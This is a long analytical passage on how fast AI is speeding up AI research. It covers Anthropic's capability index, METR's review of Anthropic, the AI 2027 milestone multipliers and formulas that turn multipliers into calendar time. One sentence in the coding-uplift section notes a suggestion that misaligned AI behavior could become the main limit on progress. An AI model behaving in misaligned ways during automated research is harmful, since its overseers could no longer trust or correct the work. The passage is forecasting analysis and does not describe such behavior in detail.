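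Recalculating the index also adds noise. In its July card, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Mythos 5 a score of 161.3. By September, new data had lowered these to 160.7 and 159.5. Mythos 5.1 was only 1.3 points ahead of Opus 5 in September, which is less than either older model's score had dropped.

Anthropic acknowledges that its other indicators also lag and that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. A finding of no speedup in September therefore mostly reflects research from earlier in the year.

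### A single jump or a faster trend

A bend in the capability trend can mean that progress has become faster, or that it jumped once and then continued at the old pace. Fitting two lines to a handful of models can't distinguish these cases, but data from later models can.

Anthropic's cards from the summer of 2026 supported a single jump in capabilities. Opus 5 was the first Opus-class model above the old trend, but its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic saw no further change in slope, though it called the picture inconclusive. Its staff had also adopted Opus 5 less widely than it would have expected after a large practical improvement in research ability. Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about the same margin as other recent Mythos-class models. In September, Anthropic concluded that the evidence suggested a "one-time event" that had raised the trend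 line without making it steeper.

The card for Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic rated the model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the company's pace of research progress due to AI, which is the level at which its safety policy applies.

### METR's review of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR had access to the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that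 faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and believed that AI accounted for most of it as of October 2026.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's view that the Mythos jump was a one-time event. A single jump of 5.8 points on top of the usual 13.6 would make a year's growth only about 1.4 times the normal amount, just below METR's interval. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration to unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. These models could have raised the trend after the models in Anthropic's public cards.

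METR and Anthropic could both be right about the causes. Growth at 1.9 times the usual rate means about 12 extra points in a year. If human research produced the 5.8-point Mythos jump, AI could still have produced the other 6.4, slightly more than half of the extra points. The two figures come from different versions of the index, so the close fit is partly coincidence. This split also leaves almost no room for other causes, such as a larger staff or more experiment compute.

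Turning METR's estimate into a progress multiplier requires two more assumptions, the share of the extra speed that comes from AI and the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms:

multiplier = 1 + AI's share × (slope ratio − 1) / algorithms' share

The table assumes that algorithms account for half of progress.

| AI's share of the extra speed | Slope ratio 1.5 | Slope ratio 1.9 | Slope ratio 2.8 |
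|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Three quarters | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| All | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

If algorithms account for two thirds instead, the middle column becomes 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4. These multipliers are relative to Anthropic's pace of research before October 2025, when it already had some help from AI. They would be somewhat higher relative to a baseline with no AI.

A multiplier of about 2 in late 2026 therefore seems plausible, well above the 1.3 that fits the evidence for the first half of the year. In METR's interviews and informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Redwood Research's formula would convert that to an overall speedup of about 3, which is more than the trend shows even if AI caused the entire acceleration. Some of the gap may be due to lag, since the newest model can't have contributed much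 to the scores yet.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points and that METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks". The estimate of 1.9 is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because calculating it requires only scores and dates.

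Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

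### What a steady trend can hide

Anthropic uses the trend mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if capabilities aren't improving faster than before, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding up progress. This inference compares the company's progress with its own past, so it would fail if ideas have become harder to find and AI is only making up for that.

In September, Anthropic repeated its August view that internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", and that there were no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. If AI was needed to maintain the rate, the multiplier was above 1 even while the trend was straight. In that case, the trend shows that progress hasn't become faster, but not that AI's contribution is small.

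The same uncertainty affects the bend that METR found. If AI accounts for all of a 1.9-fold increase in slope, and algorithms accounted for half of progress before the bend, algorithmic research is now running at 2.8 times its old pace. The multiplier is 2.8 only if researchers without AI would still work at that old pace. If they would have slowed to 70 percent of it, the multiplier is 4. If new staff and chips would have made them 30 percent faster, it is about 2.2.

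A company could narrow this range without asking any researchers to stop using AI. It knows how much compute it used to train each model, how many researchers it had, and how many chips they used for experiments, so it could estimate how fast its models' scores would have risen without AI's help and compare that with the actual trend. It would still have to guess at diminishing returns, because nobody knows how much harder the newest discoveries would have been to make without AI. But it could at least ask the researchers who made them how many more months they would have needed, which is more useful than asking whether AI helped significantly.

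## Forecasting multipliers for systems that do not exist yet

Because a future system has no users to survey or test scores to plot, forecasters have to estimate its progress multiplier by defining the system and then working out how a laboratory would use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for the four milestones in *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Definition | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's work 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for each human researcher | 5 |
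| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human researcher's whole job, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human at every cognitive task by a similar margin | 2,000 |

The gaps are measured in doublings of the value of a researcher's labor. The simulation that turns these values into dates treats them as exact, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among its limitations.

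### Five factors for the superhuman coder

For the first milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways nearly instant coding would change research and guessed a range for each. The geometric midpoint in the table is the square root of the product of the low and high ends.

| Factor | What changes | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The most valuable project can use all the experiment chips for a while | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
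| Smaller experiments | Teams redesign tests to need less compute | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | AI finds bugs before a run and stops failing runs early | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one model share blind spots | 0.8–1 | 0.89 |

The midpoints multiply to 5.8. The simulation's 90 percent interval runs from 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the true uncertainty is larger.

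Flexible prioritization contributes the most. Today, a team that gets all the chips instead of a fifth of them might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips are mostly idle while the team writes code. If the code for the next experiment is always ready, the team could work about five times as fast. The company as a whole gains less, because its other projects have to wait.

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a multiplier of 5. They thought the true value might be higher because the AI would also help choose experiments, or lower because the time people spend thinking might limit research sooner than expected.

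Kwa's method of combining coding with other work gives a lower figure. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and then becomes 100 times as fast. The serial labor acceleration is 10 if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, and 3.3 if it is 0.5. Redwood Research's formula converts these to progress multipliers of 3.5 and 1.9. A multiplier of 5 requires an acceleration of 10 and a labor exponent of 0.7, the top of the range that Redwood Research considers plausible. The calculation leaves out any AI help with work other than coding, but 5 still looks somewhat high.

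### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

For the second milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods.

| Method | Result | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply more guessed speedups on top of the superhuman coder's | 417 | 130–1,900 |
| Build up from an imagined company, using polls of researchers | 26 | 8–139 |
| Adjust Forethought's interviews with AI company staff | 24 | 5–112 |

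The second method starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast but have the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the poll of AI safety researchers to estimate its pace at about 6.6 times normal, which they rounded to 7. For this estimate, they lowered the poll's median answer for a tenfold cut in compute from 60 to 40 percent of the present pace. They used 22 percent for a thirtyfold cut, but the formula in their footnote gives 26 percent, which would raise the estimate to 7.7.

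They then made the imagined company more like one with superhuman AI researchers:

- Thirty copies of each person multiply progress by another 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at this by brainstorming what the extra labor could do, such as watching experiments as they run and pursuing theory that needs few chips.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. In their own survey, the median answer was that a company of only its best people would make progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of only its median people. A real staff is a mix, so they assumed that it is already halfway there, and the square root of 6.25 is 2.5.
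- Losing the diversity of a human staff multiplies it by something between 0.25 and 0.95, with a geometric midpoint of 0.49.

The product of 7, 3, 2.5 and 0.49 is about 26.

The result depends heavily on the first step. With the poll's median of 60 percent instead of the lowered 40, the first step is 14 and the final multiplier about 51. With the lowest of the six answers, 20 percent, the final multiplier is about 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland also realized afterwards that they had not accounted for AI systems working without sleep. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 to reflect this, for a final multiplier of about 37, but Kokotajlo preferred not to extrapolate that far from the poll.

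The third method starts from the Forethought interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at 5 for overall AI progress. They double it to get algorithmic progress and multiply by 2.5 for top-level skill, which gives 25, or 24 in their simulation.

The forecasters were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so well, and chose 25. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5 from the same survey. The third method, like the second, replaces a varied staff with copies of top researchers, yet it makes no deduction for lost diversity. Applying the second method's deduction would reduce the third's estimate from 24 to about 12.

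### Why multiplying guesses gave 417

The first method multiplies the superhuman coder's progress multiplier of 5 by seven factors. Prioritization, debugging and smaller experiments each contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3. Better research taste contributes two factors, one of 2 to 8 because more AI researchers think about each decision and one of 1.5 to 5 because each researcher has better judgment. Fancier experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, and lack of diversity contributes a factor of 0.3 to 1. The geometric midpoints of the seven ranges multiply to about 74, which gives a total multiplier of about 370, and the simulation gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the result aside because it felt too high.

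None of the seven ranges looks absurd, but small errors compound. If each factor were 1.5 times too high, the product would be about 17 times too high, which is roughly the ratio of 417 to 25. The estimated gains also tend to overlap. Stopping a failing experiment early saves fewer chips if the experiment is already small, and better judgment leaves fewer bad experiments to stop. Someone who estimates each gain separately, with everything else as it is today, counts some of the same savings more than once.

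The Forethought interviews show the same effect. Interviewees' estimates of individual speedups, such as more reliable debugging or smaller experiments, typically multiplied to about 14, but the same people said about 5 when asked directly about overall progress.

This is a problem for the superhuman coder, because its multiplier comes from the method that failed for the next milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this as a reason to go below 5.8, but they go down only to 5. If the coder's factors overlap as much as the interview answers did, the multiplier would be about 2. The direct answers may also be wrong, so 2 is no better established than 5, but a forecaster should treat 5 as one guess in a range of about 2 to 6.

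### From 25 to 2,000

The last two steps use research taste. In the survey, the best researchers at a company had about 3.25 times the taste of the median researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, rounded the result to 10, and multiplied 25 by that to get 250.

Because the gap is squared, the result is sensitive to the survey. A gap of 2 would give a multiplier of 100, and a gap of 5 would give 625. The step also assumes that better taste multiplies all research output. If better experiments help only as much as extra chips would, then with Redwood Research's compute exponent of 0.45, the multiplier rises from 25 to about 70 instead of 250.

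The forecasters estimated that superintelligence is about 1.25 more steps of the same size away, which would raise the multiplier roughly 18-fold, from 250 to about 4,400. They expected returns to shrink by then, so they used a factor of 8 instead and got 2,000. They did not calculate the size of this reduction.

### Nineteen people and a Twitter poll

| Source | Respondents | Where Kokotajlo and Lifland used it |
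|---|---|---|
| Slack poll of AI safety researchers on losing compute | 6 | The factor of 7 for 30-fold speed |
| Their survey of friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 8 | The factor of 2.5 in two methods, and the step to 250 |
| Forethought's interviews | 5 | The estimate of 24 |
| Twitter poll on gaining ten times the compute | 185 | A reason to adjust the Slack poll |

The median respondent in the largest poll expected to work between 1.2 and 2 times as fast with ten times the compute, toward the upper end of that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this poll only to support lowering the Slack poll's answer, and the size of that adjustment was a guess. The numbers in the calculation therefore come from at most 19 people, and the survey of eight affects every value from 25 upward.

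Kokotajlo and Lifland call their polls informal but better than nothing. That is fair, since nobody had better data in April 2025. They also describe their methods in enough detail that others can redo the arithmetic. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Erdil and Barnett, writing about an economic model from Epoch AI, argued that AI would speed up its own development much less than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize three arguments and answer each.

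The main dispute is about r, the number of times the value of AI research labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, better AI researchers produce the next improvement faster than the last one, even with a fixed supply of chips. If r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the one before, and AI might take a very long time to reach the later milestones. Erdil and Barnett think r is near or below 1 after accounting for how much research depends on experiments and data. Even if r starts above 1, they expect it to fall after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

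Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that r is about 4, a figure they derived from their own forecast. They assumed that building an AI as good as a median researcher would take ten years of human research, that matching the best researcher would take five more, and that this second step would make AI labor about five times as valuable. Going from 10 to 15 years is 0.58 doublings of effort and a fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings of value, so r is 2.3 divided by 0.58, or about 4. If the second step took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3. Their estimate therefore depends on their guess about research times and is not independent evidence against Erdil and Barnett.

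Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that others measure r with methods that make it too low. Davidson, whose estimate had fallen from 2 to 1.2, mainly looked at how much less compute new algorithms need to match old models. But old algorithms might never match new models, however much compute they had. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best computer programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think the correction should be larger. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

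Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that research and development explains only about 20 percent of growth in labor productivity, so most of AI's value will come from its wider use in the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that this may eventually be true. AI research could still speed up greatly, because the argument is about where economic value comes from.

The third argument is that automating AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that it may come after the automation of most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to come early, because AI companies have strong incentives and plenty of data, and because the work is mostly cognitive. AI companies have since automated coding well before most other work, as the two forecasters predicted. The evidence is weaker that choosing what to research will also be automated early.

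The AI Futures Project later moved toward Erdil and Barnett on the main dispute. Its December 2025 model estimates how quickly AI systems gain research taste from how fast they have moved through the human range on other skills, instead of deriving r from a guess about research times. In the median case, if only taste improves after AI has automated research, each doubling of the multiplier takes 20 percent longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations.

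### Corrections to the early values

The same revision lowered the multipliers for systems weaker than a superhuman coder. The old model interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the present multiplier and the superhuman coder's. If these were 1.13 and 5, a system halfway between the two in effective compute would have a multiplier of about 2.4. The group now thinks this method was too optimistic, and it also found a bug in the interpolation. Each problem accounts for about half of the overestimate in the old values.

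*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate the two raised to about 75 percent in July. The multiplier had done much worse than this average. By their own estimate, as the blog Second Thoughts pointed out, the speedup from AI was only 17 percent of what they had predicted, and the 65 percent mainly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

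The 17 percent is partly due to a change in the starting point. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which shrank the measured gain even where its view of recent systems had not changed. The multiplier forecast for 2025 was still far too high.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead introduced a method that needs far fewer guesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It uses coding uplift, the speedup on coding work alone, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help from AI, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially.

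Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the uplift will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings and about 21 months. The uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

The group's earlier model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues say nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer changes the forecast a great deal. The uplift at the Automated Coder matters much less. The uplift is 32 in the group's full model, and using that value instead of 20 adds less than four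 months.

The doubling time is harder to justify. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term capability trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised the figure to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

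Employees probably exaggerate, but Kokotajlo argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That is true only if they exaggerate the gain above 1 by a constant factor. If they always triple that gain, for example, the true uplifts are 1.08 and 2, and the gain still grows twelvefold. If they instead always overstate their total speed by 20 percent, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grows 56-fold. The early uplift is so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the growth rate considerably.

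The table shows how many months the method gives for different starting values, with an uplift of 20 at the end.

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift today 1.2 | Uplift today 2 | Uplift today 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 months | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| 8 months | 53 | 34 | 21 |

Everyone whose estimates appear in this debate would accept some of these combinations, so the method narrows the forecast less than the single figure of 21 months suggests. The trend might also speed up or slow down. The group's full model has the doubling time shrink as AI approaches full automation of coding, while Halstead suggests growth could slow if unreliable or misaligned behavior becomes the main limit on AI.

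Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift method, the time horizon method and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same answer. But the agreement adds only a little confidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift values.

An uplift of 20 on coding also gives a progress multiplier much lower than 20. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's and Redwood Research's formulas give a multiplier of between 1.7 and 2.3. The method forecasts a date for the milestone, so a forecaster still has to estimate the multiplier separately.

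### Too high for 2025, too low for 2026

In November 2026 the group found that it had erred in the other direction. In its review of Anthropic, METR had estimated a speedup of 1.9 and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent. Greenblatt had also expected less, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

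An overall speedup of 1.7 means a progress multiplier of 2.1 if algorithms contribute two thirds of progress, and 2.4 if they contribute half. A coding uplift of 20 would give roughly the same multiplier by itself. If METR is right, AI must already be helping with much more than coding, or research labor matters more than Redwood Research's formula assumes. The August starting value of 2 for coding uplift would also be much too low. Self-reports also support a higher estimate. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, which according to The Indian Express is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

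The group's correction depends on a single report about one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. At 1.4, with the same 80 percent, the progress multiplier would be only about 1.5 to 1.6. A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the redacted report "is missing too much".

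Data from other companies look less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's cover different companies and kinds of work. Progress on well-specified tests could have doubled at Anthropic while AI still struggled with the messier tasks in OpenAI's records. In that case the multiplier would be real but would apply mainly to research that a company can break into well-specified tasks.

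In response to METR's report, all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' November update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. One of their methods keeps the old model but discards every simulation that doesn't show a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moves the median later, because growth between those two points is slower than in the typical simulation that meets only the November requirement. The remaining simulations are the few that were least likely under the model, and the group is trying to work out why the model was wrong. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger TheZvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

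## Adding up progress when the multiplier changes over time

The multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in the takeoff forecast apply when a company reaches each milestone. The multiplier keeps rising between milestones, so to estimate when each one will be reached, a forecaster has to add up progress made at different speeds.

### From human-only years to calendar time

In any given week, a company gains as many weeks of human-only progress as its multiplier at the time. Over a longer period, the gains add up:

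human-only years gained = sum of (multiplier × calendar years spent at that multiplier)

A company with a multiplier of 1.2 for six months and 1.5 for the next six makes 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 years of human-only progress in one calendar year.

Forecasters usually need the reverse calculation, which converts human-only years of progress into calendar time. Suppose a milestone is ten human-only years away, and a company covers the first five at a multiplier of 2 and the other five at a multiplier of 10. The first half takes 2.5 years and the second takes 0.5, for a total of three. An easy mistake is to divide ten by the average multiplier, 6, which gives 1.7 years. This is too short because the company spends most of its time at the lower multiplier.

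When the multiplier rises smoothly, the sum becomes an integral. Let T be the human-only years in the gap, a the multiplier at the start and b the multiplier at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially between milestones. If that means exponentially with progress, the multiplier after a fraction s of the gap is a × (b/a)^s. A small piece of the gap, T × ds human-only years, takes that many years divided by the multiplier. Adding up all the pieces from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the calendar time:

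t = (T/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

T/a is the time the gap would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value. The rest of the formula is the fraction of that time needed when the multiplier rises. For a rise from 5 to 25, this fraction is 0.50, so the company needs half as long as it would at a constant 5.

The formula reproduces the median times that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation.

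| Step | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Years in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes four human-only years. They also give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the gap is zero. Counting those cases lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years.

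Because the simulation treats the multipliers as exact, calendar time is always proportional to T, and the formula works for the tails of the forecast as well as for the medians. For the step to a superhuman AI researcher, the 90th percentile is about 9.6 human-only years, which is 0.96 calendar years by the formula and 0.95 in the simulation. For the step to a superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland give the upper end of the range as 380 human-only years and 56 calendar years. The 56 looks like a misprint, because the formula gives 5.9, which fits their own upper date of 2034 for that milestone.

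The three medians add up to about 0.8 years, but the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. Each step has a long tail of slow outcomes, and a single slow step is enough to delay superintelligence, so the median of the total is usually longer than the sum of the medians.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for their forecasts. Three of them estimated that the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher would take 11.5 human-only years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected it to take one calendar year, more than three times as long as in the simulation. That implies an average multiplier of 11.5, while the formula's average for the same step is 64. The forecasters apparently thought the research was easier and the speedup much smaller. Comparing only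 the calendar times would not show the disagreement about how hard the research is.

### How should the multiplier rise between milestones?

The takeoff forecast gives multipliers only at the milestones, so the values between them depend on the interpolation. The table shows calendar time in years under five assumptions.

| How the multiplier rises | 5 to 25, over 4 human-only years | 25 to 250, over 19 | 250 to 2,000, over 95 |
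|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at the lower value until the next milestone | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Exponentially with progress | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Exponentially with calendar time | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| By the same amount every month | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| It jumps to the higher value at once | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The simulation almost certainly has the multiplier grow exponentially with progress, because only that rule matches the published times for the two later steps. Under this rule, a multiplier that goes from 5 to 25 over four human-only years of progress reaches 7.5, 11.2 and 16.7 after the first, second and third of those years. If it instead grew exponentially with calendar time, it would reach 10, 15 and 20 at the same points, and the four years of progress would take about a fifth less calendar time.

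Neither path is based on evidence, but the choice between them affects the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each additional human-only year improves the AI less than the one before. If so, the AI improves most at the start of a gap, and its multiplier should also rise fastest there. They apply this assumption only to the gap's total length. Applying it within the gap as well shortens the step to a superintelligent AI researcher from 0.30 to 0.25 years.

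Interpolation matters most when the multiplier starts close to 1. Suppose a gap would take four years with human researchers alone, and the multiplier rises from 1.13 to 5 over that gap. If the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, it reaches 2.4 halfway and the gap takes 1.8 years. If only the part above 1 grows exponentially, from 0.13 to 4, the multiplier reaches 1.7 halfway and the gap takes 2.3 years. The second path is more plausible because AI that adds 13 percent to the pace of research must improve a lot before it adds 140 percent. The AI Futures Project's later method for coding uplift also extrapolates the part above 1.

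An error in the starting multiplier also changes the estimated time more than an error of the same factor in the final one. For the gap with multipliers of 5 and 25, doubling the starting value cuts the time by 34 percent, compared with 21 percent for doubling the final value.

### Counting diminishing returns once

Diminishing returns must be counted exactly once, and Kokotajlo and Lifland include them in T. They guess that matching a company's median researcher would take ten human-only years and matching its best one would take five more, so cumulative research effort grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. The step to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34 human-only years. That step therefore takes about 19 human-only years.

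A forecaster who forgot diminishing returns would count two more steps of five years as ten years, and the formula would give 0.16 calendar years instead of 0.30. A forecaster who counted diminishing returns twice, by keeping the 19 years and also halving the multipliers because ideas are now harder to find, would get about 0.6.

How quickly returns diminish is disputed, which is easy to overlook once T includes an assumption about it. The table keeps the multipliers at 25 and 250 and changes only r, the returns to research effort.

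| Returns to research, r | Human-only years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 19 | 0.3 |
| 2 (Davidson's estimate of 2022) | 60 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 (Davidson's later estimate) | 204 | 3.2 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland may be right that Davidson's values are too low, but a forecast that changes from four months to three years depends more on r than on the multipliers.

### Errors in the inputs

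Some mistakes come from confusing the multiplier with its increment above 1. "AI makes research 50 percent faster" and "AI makes research 1.5 times as fast" mean the same thing, but a program may expect either 0.5 or 1.5. The code for the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* stores the increment and adds the 1 during the calculation. Entering 25 instead of 24 hardly changes the result, but entering 1.1 instead of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 2.1, so a gap of four human-only years takes 1.9 calendar years instead of 3.6.

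Small early multipliers deserve care because they apply for years. In Lifland's version of that forecast, removing all AI speedups before the superhuman coder milestone moves its median date from about the beginning of 2029 to March 2031.

Another mistake is to treat today's pace as the human-only pace. A forecaster might extrapolate recent algorithmic progress and find that a milestone is four years away. If AI already gave a multiplier of 1.3 over the period behind the trend, those four years represent 5.2 years of human-only progress. Entering T = 4 together with a multiplier that rises from 1.3 to 5 counts AI's current contribution twice, and gives 1.7 calendar years instead of the correct 2.2. This error was negligible when multipliers were around 1.05, but it halves the forecast when the current multiplier is 2.

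People also use different units for T. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in human-only years of algorithmic progress, with training compute held fixed. Others mean years of overall AI progress, about half of which comes from more compute, so four of their years are equivalent to roughly eight years of algorithmic progress. With a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25, four years of overall progress would take 0.8 calendar years if compute stops growing and about 0.7 if it keeps growing at its usual pace. Entering T = 4 would wrongly give 0.4.

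### Time to train the next model

The formula assumes that every discovery immediately improves the AIs doing the research. But a company has to train a model with the new methods before that model can help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found no direct evidence on how much this delay slows progress, but notes that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Under the formula, a company goes from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher in less than five months.

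A simple simulation shows how large the effect could be for all three gaps (4, 19 and 95 human-only years), assuming the multiplier rises only when the company releases a new model.

| New model | Calendar years from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Continuously | 0.86 |
| Every month | 1.06 |
| Every three months | 1.38 |

Even the bottom row is optimistic, since it assumes each new model incorporates everything the company knows on the day of its release. A model that spent three months in training would lack the discoveries made during those months. Near the end of the process, those would be most of the discoveries made so far.

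Companies can avoid some of the delay by further training an existing model, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, where it generally does not train a new model from scratch after the superhuman coder. They can also use better algorithms to finish a training run sooner instead of making the model more capable. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, but it gives up the better model it could have had. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a report arguing that retraining is unlikely to determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. Retraining could still affect forecast dates, as the table suggests, because a six-month delay is large in a forecast of one year.

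### When progress itself sets the multiplier

In all these calculations, the forecaster chooses the multiplier at both ends of a gap in advance. In a feedback model, better AI does more research, that research improves the AI, and the model calculates the multiplier from how far this process has gone.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation for the period after AI has taken over all AI research:

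rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and E is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more labor, and β describes how much harder research gets as the software improves. With a fixed amount of labor, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

Under full automation, E depends on A. A company that doubles the efficiency of running its models can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. If the company instead uses better algorithms to train more capable models, Chan and colleagues assume that the gain is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. In either case, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the returns parameter r = λ/β is greater than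 1, and slows down if it is less than 1.

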